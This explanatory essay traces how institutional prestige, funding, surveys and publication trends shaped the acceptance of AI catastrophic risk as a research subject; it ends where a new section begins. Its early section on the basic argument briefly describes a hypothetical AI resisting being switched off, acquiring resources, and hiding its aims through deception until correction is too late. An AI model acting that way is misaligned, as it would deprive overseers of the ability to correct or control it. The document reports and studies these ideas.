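# How institutional prestige shaped the acceptance of AI catastrophic risk as a research subject

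## AI catastrophic risk and its standing in science since 2000

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, a permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. Writers on the subject use the term "existential risk" for a risk of extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Around 2000, most people who discussed these risks were futurists without university affiliations. As of 2026, researchers study them at universities, government institutes and the companies that build the most capable AI models.

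On 1 January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught writer, posted a text titled "The Plan to Singularity" to three mailing lists for futurists and transhumanists, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too fast to comprehend. Scientists who noticed such writing tended to avoid associating themselves with it. The astronomer Martin Rees, himself worried about humanity's survival, placed the singularity's best-known prophets "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in it to belief in the Rapture, as Burden recounts in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), a history of the field.

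In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement, gave the assessment of loss-of-control risk its own section, alongside the ordinary testing of AI systems. Two months later, 42 mathematicians who were Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, wrote to its president about the pace of AI development. Green announced the letter in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026).

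This history does not show whether the danger is real. People who think it is imaginary have, if anything, more reason to ask how it became an accepted research subject.

### The basic claim

The claim is that an AI system more capable than people, pursuing goals they did not intend, could escape their control. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that the danger rises with capability, because a more capable model is both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape.

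Warnings of this kind are older than 2000, but the argument took its standard form in the following decade and a half. Burden compresses it into three steps:

1. AI will improve in a sudden jump, which produces a generally capable system with goals of its own and the power to dominate the rest of the world.
2. Almost any goal such a system might have would lead to catastrophe.
3. So building the system leads to catastrophe, unless its designers take great care.

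One argument for AI catastrophic risk rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for nearly every final aim. A system cannot reach its goal once somebody has switched it off, and more resources almost always help, so it has reason to resist interference and acquire resources whatever its goal. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this with a machine whose only task is to make as many paperclips as possible, and that ends up turning the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. Changing the task to "make one million paperclips, then stop" does not obviously help, because the machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly and so has a reason to keep counting, with ever more equipment. Bostrom also argued that a more intelligent machine would not drift towards kinder goals, because any level of intelligence is compatible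 with almost any goal.

Critics have attacked each step. Paul Christiano, a researcher who thinks the danger is serious, pointed out that new technologies usually follow slightly worse versions, which makes a sudden jump unlikely. Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the goals AI systems will have can be inferred from most possible goals. Most conceivable arrangements of an aeroplane's windows have at least one open, but planes fly with them closed because engineers select hard for that. Developers might likewise notice bad behaviour in weaker systems and correct it. Burden replies that gradual progress can also end badly, and that a system good at deception might hide its aims until it was too late to correct them. On this view, the argument remains plausible but unproven.

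Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary widely. The most thorough evaluation that Burden knew of in 2023 gave 5 percent by 2070. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* discusses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that uses 75 percent over a period of full-speed AI progress. The paper models such probabilities with a hazard rate, as other researchers do for environmental catastrophes, although nobody has measured the rate for AI. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01 in each month, given that none has happened yet, the hazard adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

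In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control and that the likelihood, nature and timing of the future risk remained uncertain. By September, Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

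In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. The study's examples of catastrophe include financial losses above $100 billion, which a severe cyberattack could cause without killing anyone, so the panel's estimates are not estimates of extinction risk.

### Prestige, credibility, legitimacy and acceptance

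Suppose a doctoral student asks to write a thesis on whether AI systems could escape human control, and the professors in the department agree even though they think the chance is tiny. They are treating the question as a proper one to study, which is all that legitimacy means. Acceptance is legitimacy in practice, and it includes the student's supervision, stipend and eventual degree, as well as publication, funding, academic posts and serious debate. The student has not thereby gained credibility, which is the readiness of others to believe a particular claim or source, because the professors still think the chance is tiny.

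Prestige is the standing that a person or institution already has, regardless of the merit of a particular claim. A journalist or grant officer may read a thesis from a department at a famous university with more respect than its examiners had for it.

A famous scientist can also convince newspaper readers that a danger is real even when no department would let a student research it.

Some people consider AI catastrophic risk a legitimate research subject but do not find forecasts of imminent extinction credible. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro then wrote, in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), that there were good reasons to investigate catastrophic AI risks but no defensible basis for presenting extinction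 within four years as established science. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* likewise wanted tighter oversight in response to incidents already on record, but saw no reason to panic.

### The people and institutions involved

Eliezer Yudkowsky never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that such a system might not share human values. The institute then turned most of its research to what is now called alignment, the problem of making an AI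 system pursue the goals or values that people intend. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI led to the forum LessWrong, where many alignment researchers still publish. MIRI now regards extinction as the default outcome and wants AI development to stop until somebody solves alignment.

Philosophers brought the idea of AI catastrophic risk into universities. Nick Bostrom published the paperclip example in a 2003 paper, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and collected the arguments in his book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

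Computer scientists in universities were slower to accept the subject, though there were exceptions such as Stuart Russell, who founded a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. David Krueger of the University of Montreal says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the feeling to being suspicious of someone recruiting for a religion. Rees had made a similar comparison some twenty years before. Opinion has since changed considerably. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, though they may have had reasons other than fear of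 extinction.

Much of the money has come from people close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of its members also hold to longtermism, the view that improving the far future, in which vast numbers of people may live, is a moral priority now. The movement's best-known funder in this area, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Since January 2024, it has granted more than $205 million to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

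A different community, often called AI ethics, works on algorithmic bias, misinformation, breaches of privacy and the concentration of power in private hands. Its relationship with catastrophic-risk researchers is awkward, partly because of the term "AI safety". In its broad sense, the term covers all research meant to prevent harm from AI, but many people use it only for catastrophic risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, document the narrow usage and argue for the broad one. The definition matters in practice because the boundaries of a field affect whom outsiders regard as an expert and whose concerns reach politicians.

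Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025.

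Governments were the last to take up the subject. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for its second edition. That edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the first edition covered.

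These groups overlap a good deal. Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and later led safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Chronology

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute | MIRI |
| 2003 | Bostrom publishes the paperclip thought experiment | Transformer |
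| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford | Burden |
| 2012 | Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, takes off | Burden |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Burden |
| 2016 | Russell founds the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley | Transformer |
| 2016 | Dario Amodei and colleagues publish an early technical agenda for AI safety | Harding and Kirk-Giannini |
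| May 2023 | AI scientists and company heads sign the extinction statement | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2023 | Governments hold the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | Bengio and colleagues |
| January 2025 | The first *International AI Safety Report* appears | Bengio and colleagues |
| September 2026 | 42 mathematician Fellows write to the president of the Royal Society | Green |

### Why the effect of prestige is hard to isolate

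Elite universities, eminent scientists, professional bodies and later the AI companies each gave or withheld their backing for research on AI catastrophic risk. The prestige of that backing may have brought acceptance sooner than the arguments alone would have. It may also have changed, and on one view worsened, how the problem is framed, meaning what people call it, which harms they include in it and what they would count as solving it.

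That answer is hard to test because eminent support, money and the capability of AI systems all grew together. *Superintelligence* drew praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, but it appeared two years into the deep learning boom, and Burden credits the book and the boom jointly with attracting talent and funding. The 2023 extinction statement came out while ChatGPT was making the power of language models obvious to the public, and MIRI credits ChatGPT's success with the much wider discussion of extinction that year. These factors also influence one another. A foundation may fund a subject because a famous scientist has endorsed it, and the scientist may have endorsed it after watching the models improve.

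Prestige can also make a claim less credible. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball treats AI doom as a story that the AI industry has imposed. Readers who agree will trust the warning less because it comes from AI companies.

The Royal Society letter shows how hard it is to separate the influence of prestige from that of AI's progress, even when industry ties are excluded. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states at the outset that none of its signatories had any significant involvement with AI companies. Within a day the number of signatories had risen to almost 200, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Terence Tao, probably the best-known mathematician alive, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the industry. Company money is therefore a poor explanation of this letter. Green argued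 for it on the grounds that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, can see for themselves how fast AI is developing. The signatories' fellowships helped to get them a hearing, and AI's progress gave them their argument, but this episode alone cannot show how much each mattered.

Better evidence would come from cases where readers judged the same work differently depending on who had signed it, or from other sciences where eminent people backed a warning while the technology it concerned was not advancing.

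## What counts as acceptance, and how much there has been

Assessing whether prestige sped up acceptance requires knowing how much acceptance there has been. Four parts of acceptance can be checked separately: whether researchers can discuss AI catastrophic risk without ridicule, whether mainstream journals and conferences publish work on it, whether funding and jobs exist, and whether newcomers can train in it. Belief that the risk is substantial is strictly a matter of credibility, but it is also worth measuring because people so often treat it as the test of acceptance.

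The five measures of acceptance do not rise together. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared surveys of AI researchers over several years. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023, but the median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5 percent. The comparison is a little rough, since only 167 people answered the priority question in 2016, and the definition of AI safety research they read also covered work such as making algorithms easier to interpret.

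### Open discussion

Ridicule is rarely recorded, so the evidence on this measure is mostly descriptions of how people regarded the subject. Müller and Bostrom wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that some people worried about superintelligent AI while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction. Kauk wrote in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) that the question of extinction had moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate.

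Employees of AI companies now give public numerical estimates of the danger. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for extinction within a decade. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites this alongside a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

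People can be free to speak about AI risk without their colleagues respecting what they say. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers to what extent public concern about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55 percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

### Publication in mainstream venues

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, about 2.8 percent of all the papers collected. The yearly total for safety and ethics together rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, though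 some of the rise may reflect bigger conferences. The 2025 total of 1,275 excludes two of the largest conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, whose proceedings were not yet available.

Much of what researchers publish as AI safety has little to do with catastrophe. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples that make a classifier perform badly. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and its most cited papers cover the questions closest to loss of control, namely whether an AI agent would let people correct it and what happens when an agent can modify its own code.

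The review's search method probably pushed its result in that direction. Any paper on machine learning with a word beginning "robust" in its title, abstract or keywords could enter the screening, and robustness to noise is a standard engineering concern. The review also left out posts on forums such as LessWrong, and its search closed in November 2023, so it doesn't cover later work. Even so, a rising count of AI safety papers is weak evidence that journals and conferences have accepted research on catastrophe in particular.

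The field still has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) noted this in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, though safety workshops had by then become regular events at the large AI conferences NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, also found no such conference. They took 1,770 AI ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences that began in 2018. For safety, they started with 383 papers they had collected earlier and gathered another 1,397, up to July 2025, from a list of 35 laboratories and from individual authors.

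This does not obviously count against acceptance, because a subject whose papers get into NeurIPS has less need of a separate conference. Some researchers have also never tried to publish there. David Krueger, a Montreal professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, he tended to hear three answers: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

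### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller also used the papers they collected to study collaboration. They took the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection and linked any two who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1 percent of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. That figure covers both fields, so it doesn't measure how isolated AI safety is on its own. The share was 73.5 percent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers.

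The overall figure is higher than the figure for either community because a link between the two counts against each community separately but only once in the total. Suppose there are 100 links between the communities, 277 within safety, and 215 within ethics. The within-community share is then 277 out of 377 (73.5 percent) for safety, 215 out of 315 (about 68 percent) for ethics, and 492 out of 592 (83.1 percent) overall.

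The sums come out this neatly only with two groups, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, just over half, had a mixed record of safety and ethics terms. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these people out of the calculation or assigned each of them to one group. Either way, the headline figure doesn't show how many researchers work on both subjects.

The division between safety and ethics researchers is still real. If two groups of about this size chose co-authors at random, roughly half of their links would be inside the group, and when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, they almost never saw a separation as strong as the one they measured. Their other main finding, that contact between the communities depends on a few people, is weaker. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was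 52.9 percent with shuffled labels. Most of that concentration comes from the network's general shape, in which a few prolific authors connect everybody.

The study establishes that two groups who both want to prevent harm from AI mostly work apart. It does not measure how well AI safety has integrated into wider science, because its network leaves out the other 95,887 papers. If a safety researcher writes ten papers with colleagues in computer vision, and none of them matches a safety or ethics term, those links do not appear. The field could be well integrated into computer science and still produce the same 83.1 percent.

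### Money, posts and training

The most reliable recent figure for funding is the $205 million that Coefficient Giving has granted since January 2024, but it covers one donor and includes grants to non-profits and individuals as well as universities. According to Transformer, government science agencies have shown only limited interest in alignment research. Much of the money is therefore better evidence of acceptance among philanthropists than in the scientific establishment.

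The number of researchers is hard to count. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety terms, but 8,401 of them, nearly nine in ten, had just one paper in the collection. Some were probably students on their first project, and others established researchers who worked on safety briefly and moved on. The remaining 1,233 are an undercount of the whole field, because they exclude people who also write about ethics or who publish outside the collection. That number is still too high for catastrophic risk alone, since the safety terms include work on the security and robustness of present-day systems.

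Growth has been steepest in training. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in alignment, have risen about 20-fold in three years, and Transformer reports that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. This figure counts applications, not places, and some applicants may be people who would once have taken another route into the field. But so large a rise is hard to explain unless many more people now see the subject as a possible career.

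Some of this demand has reached universities. Naomi Saphra, who described the old suspicion of the field, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, with no shortage of students. Student interest can grow well before universities create professorships. Academic posts are also hard to count, because a professor who studies loss of control may have a title that mentions only machine learning, philosophy or law.

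Funding and training can grow with very little acceptance by universities or journals. A graduate can train at MATS, live on a donor's grant and publish on LessWrong without needing an academic department or a peer reviewer to approve of the subject.

### Belief that the risk is substantial

The best evidence on belief comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a preprint later published as a journal article, reports the 2023 survey. The team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five large AI conferences or in a leading machine learning journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent.

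Each participant saw one of three questions about extinction.

| What respondents gave a probability for (2023) | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

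The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. In the second row, the median for extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, but the same gap appeared in 2022, so chance is not a good explanation. Mentioning loss of control probably made it easier to imagine. In a related experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked about the size of the risk. The survey is therefore poor evidence for any exact number, though it is good evidence that many AI researchers do not dismiss extinction.

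The usual objection to the survey is that worried people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which the survey's lead author wrote in October 2025, responds that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and that the organisers paid people to take part. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Most tellingly, respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, and they are unlikely to have taken part to sound an alarm. Senior researchers did reply less often. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that those with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted, though seniority made little difference to the answers.

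Other surveys gave lower or at least different results. In 2019, a separate team asked machine learning authors a similar question about long-run outcomes, and the median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In a 2022 survey, 36 percent of the computational linguistics researchers who responded agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but only about one in twenty of those eligible took part. In another 2022 study, AI experts gave a median probability of 3 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100, while people with strong forecasting records gave 0.38 percent.

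Newer figures are scarce. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025, and Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the human benchmark in November 2026. The survey that Sandle reported that month found a majority for slowing or stopping, which suggests that opinion has moved. In 2023 only about 35 percent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. But the two surveys asked different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

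The median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance to something as bad as extinction in 2016, when most academics regarded alignment as fringe, and the median was the same in 2023. If researchers' estimates did not change, eminent supporters cannot have won acceptance mainly by convincing them that the danger was greater than they had thought. The supporters may instead have made it respectable to work on a possibility that many researchers already took somewhat seriously. People tend to answer in round numbers, which could hide a small shift in the median, but the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023.

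People also seem able to form beliefs about the risk without knowing much about the research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which many experts highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts.

### Conference authors and famous names

News stories about AI risk usually quote famous people, and the estimate they report depends on whom they quote. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent, for the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun's fellow pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio give 10 to 20 percent. An average of these estimates would have no clear meaning, because some are for extinction, others are for any permanent loss of human power, and they cover different periods.

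Event audiences are self-selected too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how attendees at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among conference authors. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys, but a gap that large is due in good part to who chose to attend.

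A surveyor can use the list of authors at a large conference, which somebody else compiled for another purpose. The surveyor can write to everyone on it, count those who do not reply and check whether they differ from those who do. This is not possible with a handful of celebrities. Conference authors also review papers, supervise students and sit on hiring committees, so their opinions bear directly on acceptance. They have no special skill at forecasting, and their answers cannot settle how large the risk is, but those answers are better evidence of what the profession thinks than the opinions of celebrities are.

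The table uses the nearest available date for each column. For belief, the newest median is from 2023. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Measure | About 2005 | About 2015 | About 2020 | About 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | Martin Rees compares belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture | Müller and Bostrom: some ignore the issue or consider it science fiction | Dean and colleagues: a nascent field, with regular workshops at large conferences | Kauk: part of mainstream scientific and policy debate |
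| Publication | — | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh: output grows from 2016 | Roytburg and Miller: 510 safety and ethics papers in 2020 | Roytburg and Miller: 1,871 safety and ethics papers in 2024 |
| Funding and posts | Bostrom founds an institute at Oxford | Russell founds a centre at Berkeley in 2016 | — | Transformer: over $205 million from one donor since January 2024; no count of posts |
| Training | — | — | — | Transformer: MATS applications up about 20-fold in three years |
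| Belief (median probability of an extremely bad outcome) | — | Grace and colleagues: 5% in 2016 | Grace and colleagues, citing another team: 2% in 2019 | Grace and colleagues: 5% in 2023 |

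## How prestige affects which ideas scientists take up

Scientists cannot read everything in their field or check everything they read, so they decide what to read and trust partly by who wrote it. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described how this gives eminent scientists too much credit for their contributions and unknown scientists too little for comparable ones. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have much receive more and those who have little lose even that.

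Merton relied mainly on interviews that Harriet Zuckerman had conducted with Nobel laureates. The laureates had seen famous scientists get more credit than lesser-known ones for joint papers, where readers remember the famous name, and for discoveries that two people made separately. One physicist recalled that when he was unknown, a famous man got the credit for something he had also worked out. Once he was famous himself, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton trusted this testimony more because it came from people who had benefited from the effect, though it still relies on their memories.

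Prestige affects who gets credit for an idea, and it can also affect whether the idea spreads. A famous source gets more readers, who forgive more of its weaknesses, and its support for an idea makes that idea less risky for others to work on.

### Getting read

Competition for readers was already severe in the 1960s. Studies that Merton cites found that any one chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and that psychologists based 15 to 23 percent of their reading choices on who the author was. Merton thought this habit could be self-confirming, because readers who expect a paper to be important read it more carefully and so get more out of it.

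*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a famous name attracts reviewers. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a junior colleague at the same university. The invitations named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5 percent agreed to review the paper under Smith's name, 30.7 percent with no name and 28.5 percent under Inoua's. Smith's name attracted reviewers, but Inoua's did not clearly deter them, since the gap between his name and no name could easily be chance.

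### Forgiving weak evidence

Huber and colleagues also tested whether the author's name affected reviewers' opinions of the paper. They used only people who had accepted an invitation that named no author, so that Smith's admirers could not select themselves into his group. These reviewers then received the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it, and about 100 in each group sent a report.

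| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Chance that neither of two reviewers rejects | Reviewers who agreed that the subject was worth investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 23% | 59% | 76% |
| None | 48% | 27% | 50% |
| Junior researcher | 65% | 12% | 42% |

Each reviewer had a 77 percent chance of not rejecting the paper under Smith's name, so the chance that neither of two reviewers would reject it was 0.77 × 0.77, or about 59 percent. A single reviewer was about twice as likely to let the paper through under Smith's name as under Inoua's, but two reviewers were nearly five times as likely to both let it through. An editor can overrule a reviewer, but the first round matters a great deal at this journal, which published 93 percent of the papers it sent back for revision.

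The calculation assumes that the two reviewers decide independently, which is reasonable if the editor picks them at random. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites an average correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript, but much of that agreement presumably exists because some manuscripts are better than others, and here the manuscript is always the same.

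The last column of the table matters most for the acceptance of a new subject, because it comes close to measuring legitimacy. Half the reviewers thought the subject worth investigating when they saw no name, and three quarters did when they saw Smith's. Inoua's name made no clear difference. The data were the same in every version, but about three in five reviewers agreed that the data supported the conclusions when they saw Smith's name, compared with a little over a third of those who saw no name and about a fifth of those who saw Inoua's.

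The experiment used one paper in one field, and the contrast between its authors was extreme. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. The experiment also overstates an unknown author's disadvantage when reviewers see the name in the invitation. Reviewers who knew the paper was by Inoua when they agreed to read it judged it more gently, and the difference from anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

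People often cite an older experiment by Peters and Ceci (1982) for the same point. As *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts, they took twelve articles by authors at prestigious institutions and resubmitted them to the psychology journals that had printed them, with made-up, low-status affiliations. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. The journals rejected eight of the nine articles that went through review again, mostly for supposedly serious flaws in their methods. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original affiliations. Reviewers agree so little that new ones might have rejected many of the articles even then.

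### Making a subject safer for others

A young researcher who chooses a subject that others doubt may find it hard to publish, win grants or get hired. A senior colleague who vouches for the work reduces that risk. There is less evidence for this effect than for prestige's effects on what scientists read and how they judge it, partly because people who avoid a subject leave no record of the papers they did not write.

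*Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review by Boudreau (2026), describes an experiment at a conference on judgement and decision-making. Each of the 530 submissions went both to reviewers who saw the authors' names and to reviewers who did not. When reviewers saw the names, a submission scored 0.19 standard deviations higher for each step up in its co-authors' average academic rank. This advantage largely disappeared when the names were hidden. Junior researchers therefore seem to benefit from writing with a professor, at least when reviewers know who the co-authors are.

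The laureates in Merton's article saw a drawback for junior researchers who publish only with a famous co-author, because a hiring committee may wonder how much of the work was their own. Those who later did good work independently tended to recover the lost credit, and the earlier collaboration then often helped them.

How much a sponsor can help also depends on how harshly reviewers treat unusual work. *Is novel research worth doing?* found that reviewers' recommendations at 49 journals had little to do with how novel a paper was. Reviewers of research proposals may be less tolerant. In a study that Boudreau describes, scores rose with a little novelty and fell sharply for the most novel proposals. A subject that colleagues regard as science fiction is probably closer to those most novel proposals, though neither study measured ridicule.

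### How topics move between departments

Prestige can also help an idea spread even when nobody favours famous names. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, studied this using data on 5,032 faculty at all 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates. Eighteen of those departments had trained half of the faculty. When graduates of these 18 take jobs elsewhere, they bring their research interests with them.

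To test whether topics spread this way, the team searched the titles of about 200,000 papers by 2,583 of these academics for five topics. The team counted a department as adopting a topic when one of its members first published on it. If that person was a new hire who had already worked on the topic, the team attributed the adoption to hiring.

Of the 241 adoptions found, 88 (37 percent) came through hiring. In 81 percent of those cases, the topic moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. This is roughly what one would expect from academic hiring in general, since only 9 to 14 percent of academics get a post at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them.

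Some adoptions will coincidentally look like the result of hiring, especially if many people work on the topic. Morgan and colleagues therefore shuffled the paper titles at random among the academics and counted again. For mechanism design, which studies how to design rules for auctions and similar systems, 48 percent of the departments that adopted the topic did so through hiring, compared with 21 percent in the shuffled data. The difference was also significant for topic modelling, incremental computing and quantum computing. For deep learning, the figures were 35 and 34 percent, so hiring had no detectable effect.

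Morgan and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Their publication data covered only some of the faculty, so they may have missed adoptions through hiring. Deep learning may be a less specialised and less clearly defined topic than the others. Or it may have been such a good idea that academics everywhere took it up without needing a new colleague to introduce it. The numbers fit this last explanation fairly well. Hiring accounted for the same share of adoptions in deep learning as in topic modelling, but chance alone would produce a higher share in deep learning, as happens when a topic is popular everywhere. Prestige may matter less for an idea when anyone can see its results. For the same reason, AI's own progress is a serious rival explanation for the acceptance of AI catastrophic risk.

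The team then simulated how far an idea would spread if it could travel only along hiring links. The simulation works like a model of an epidemic:

1. One department starts with the idea.
2. Each department that has just adopted the idea gets one chance to pass it along each of its links to departments that have hired its graduates. It succeeds with probability p.
3. The simulation stops when no new department adopts the idea.

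Here p stands for the quality of the idea and does not depend on where the idea began, so the simulation includes no bias toward prestigious universities. Their ideas still spread further because they have more graduates in more places. This advantage was greatest for weak ideas. A very good idea tended to spread widely from almost anywhere, though more slowly from the edges of the network.

Morgan and colleagues found a formula for the trade-off between an idea's quality and the prestige of the university it comes from. How far the idea spreads depends only on p ÷ −log(1 − d), where p, the measure of quality, is the idea's chance of passing along each link, and d is the university's place in the prestige ranking (0.1 for the top tenth, 0.2 for the next tenth and so on). If an idea from the top tenth has a 2 percent chance of passing along each link, an idea from the fifth tenth needs a chance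 of about 13 percent to spread equally far, and an idea from the ninth tenth needs about 44 percent.

These figures apply only to the model and are not estimates for real ideas, which also spread through papers, conferences and friendships. When the team let ideas occasionally jump to departments they could not reach through hiring, the least prestigious universities did a little better and the advantage at the top hardly changed. The model also leaves out ideas that start outside universities, as much of the early work on AI catastrophic risk did. Such an idea cannot spread through hiring until a department adopts it, and which department adopts it first could matter a good deal.

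### Evidence that the effect is small

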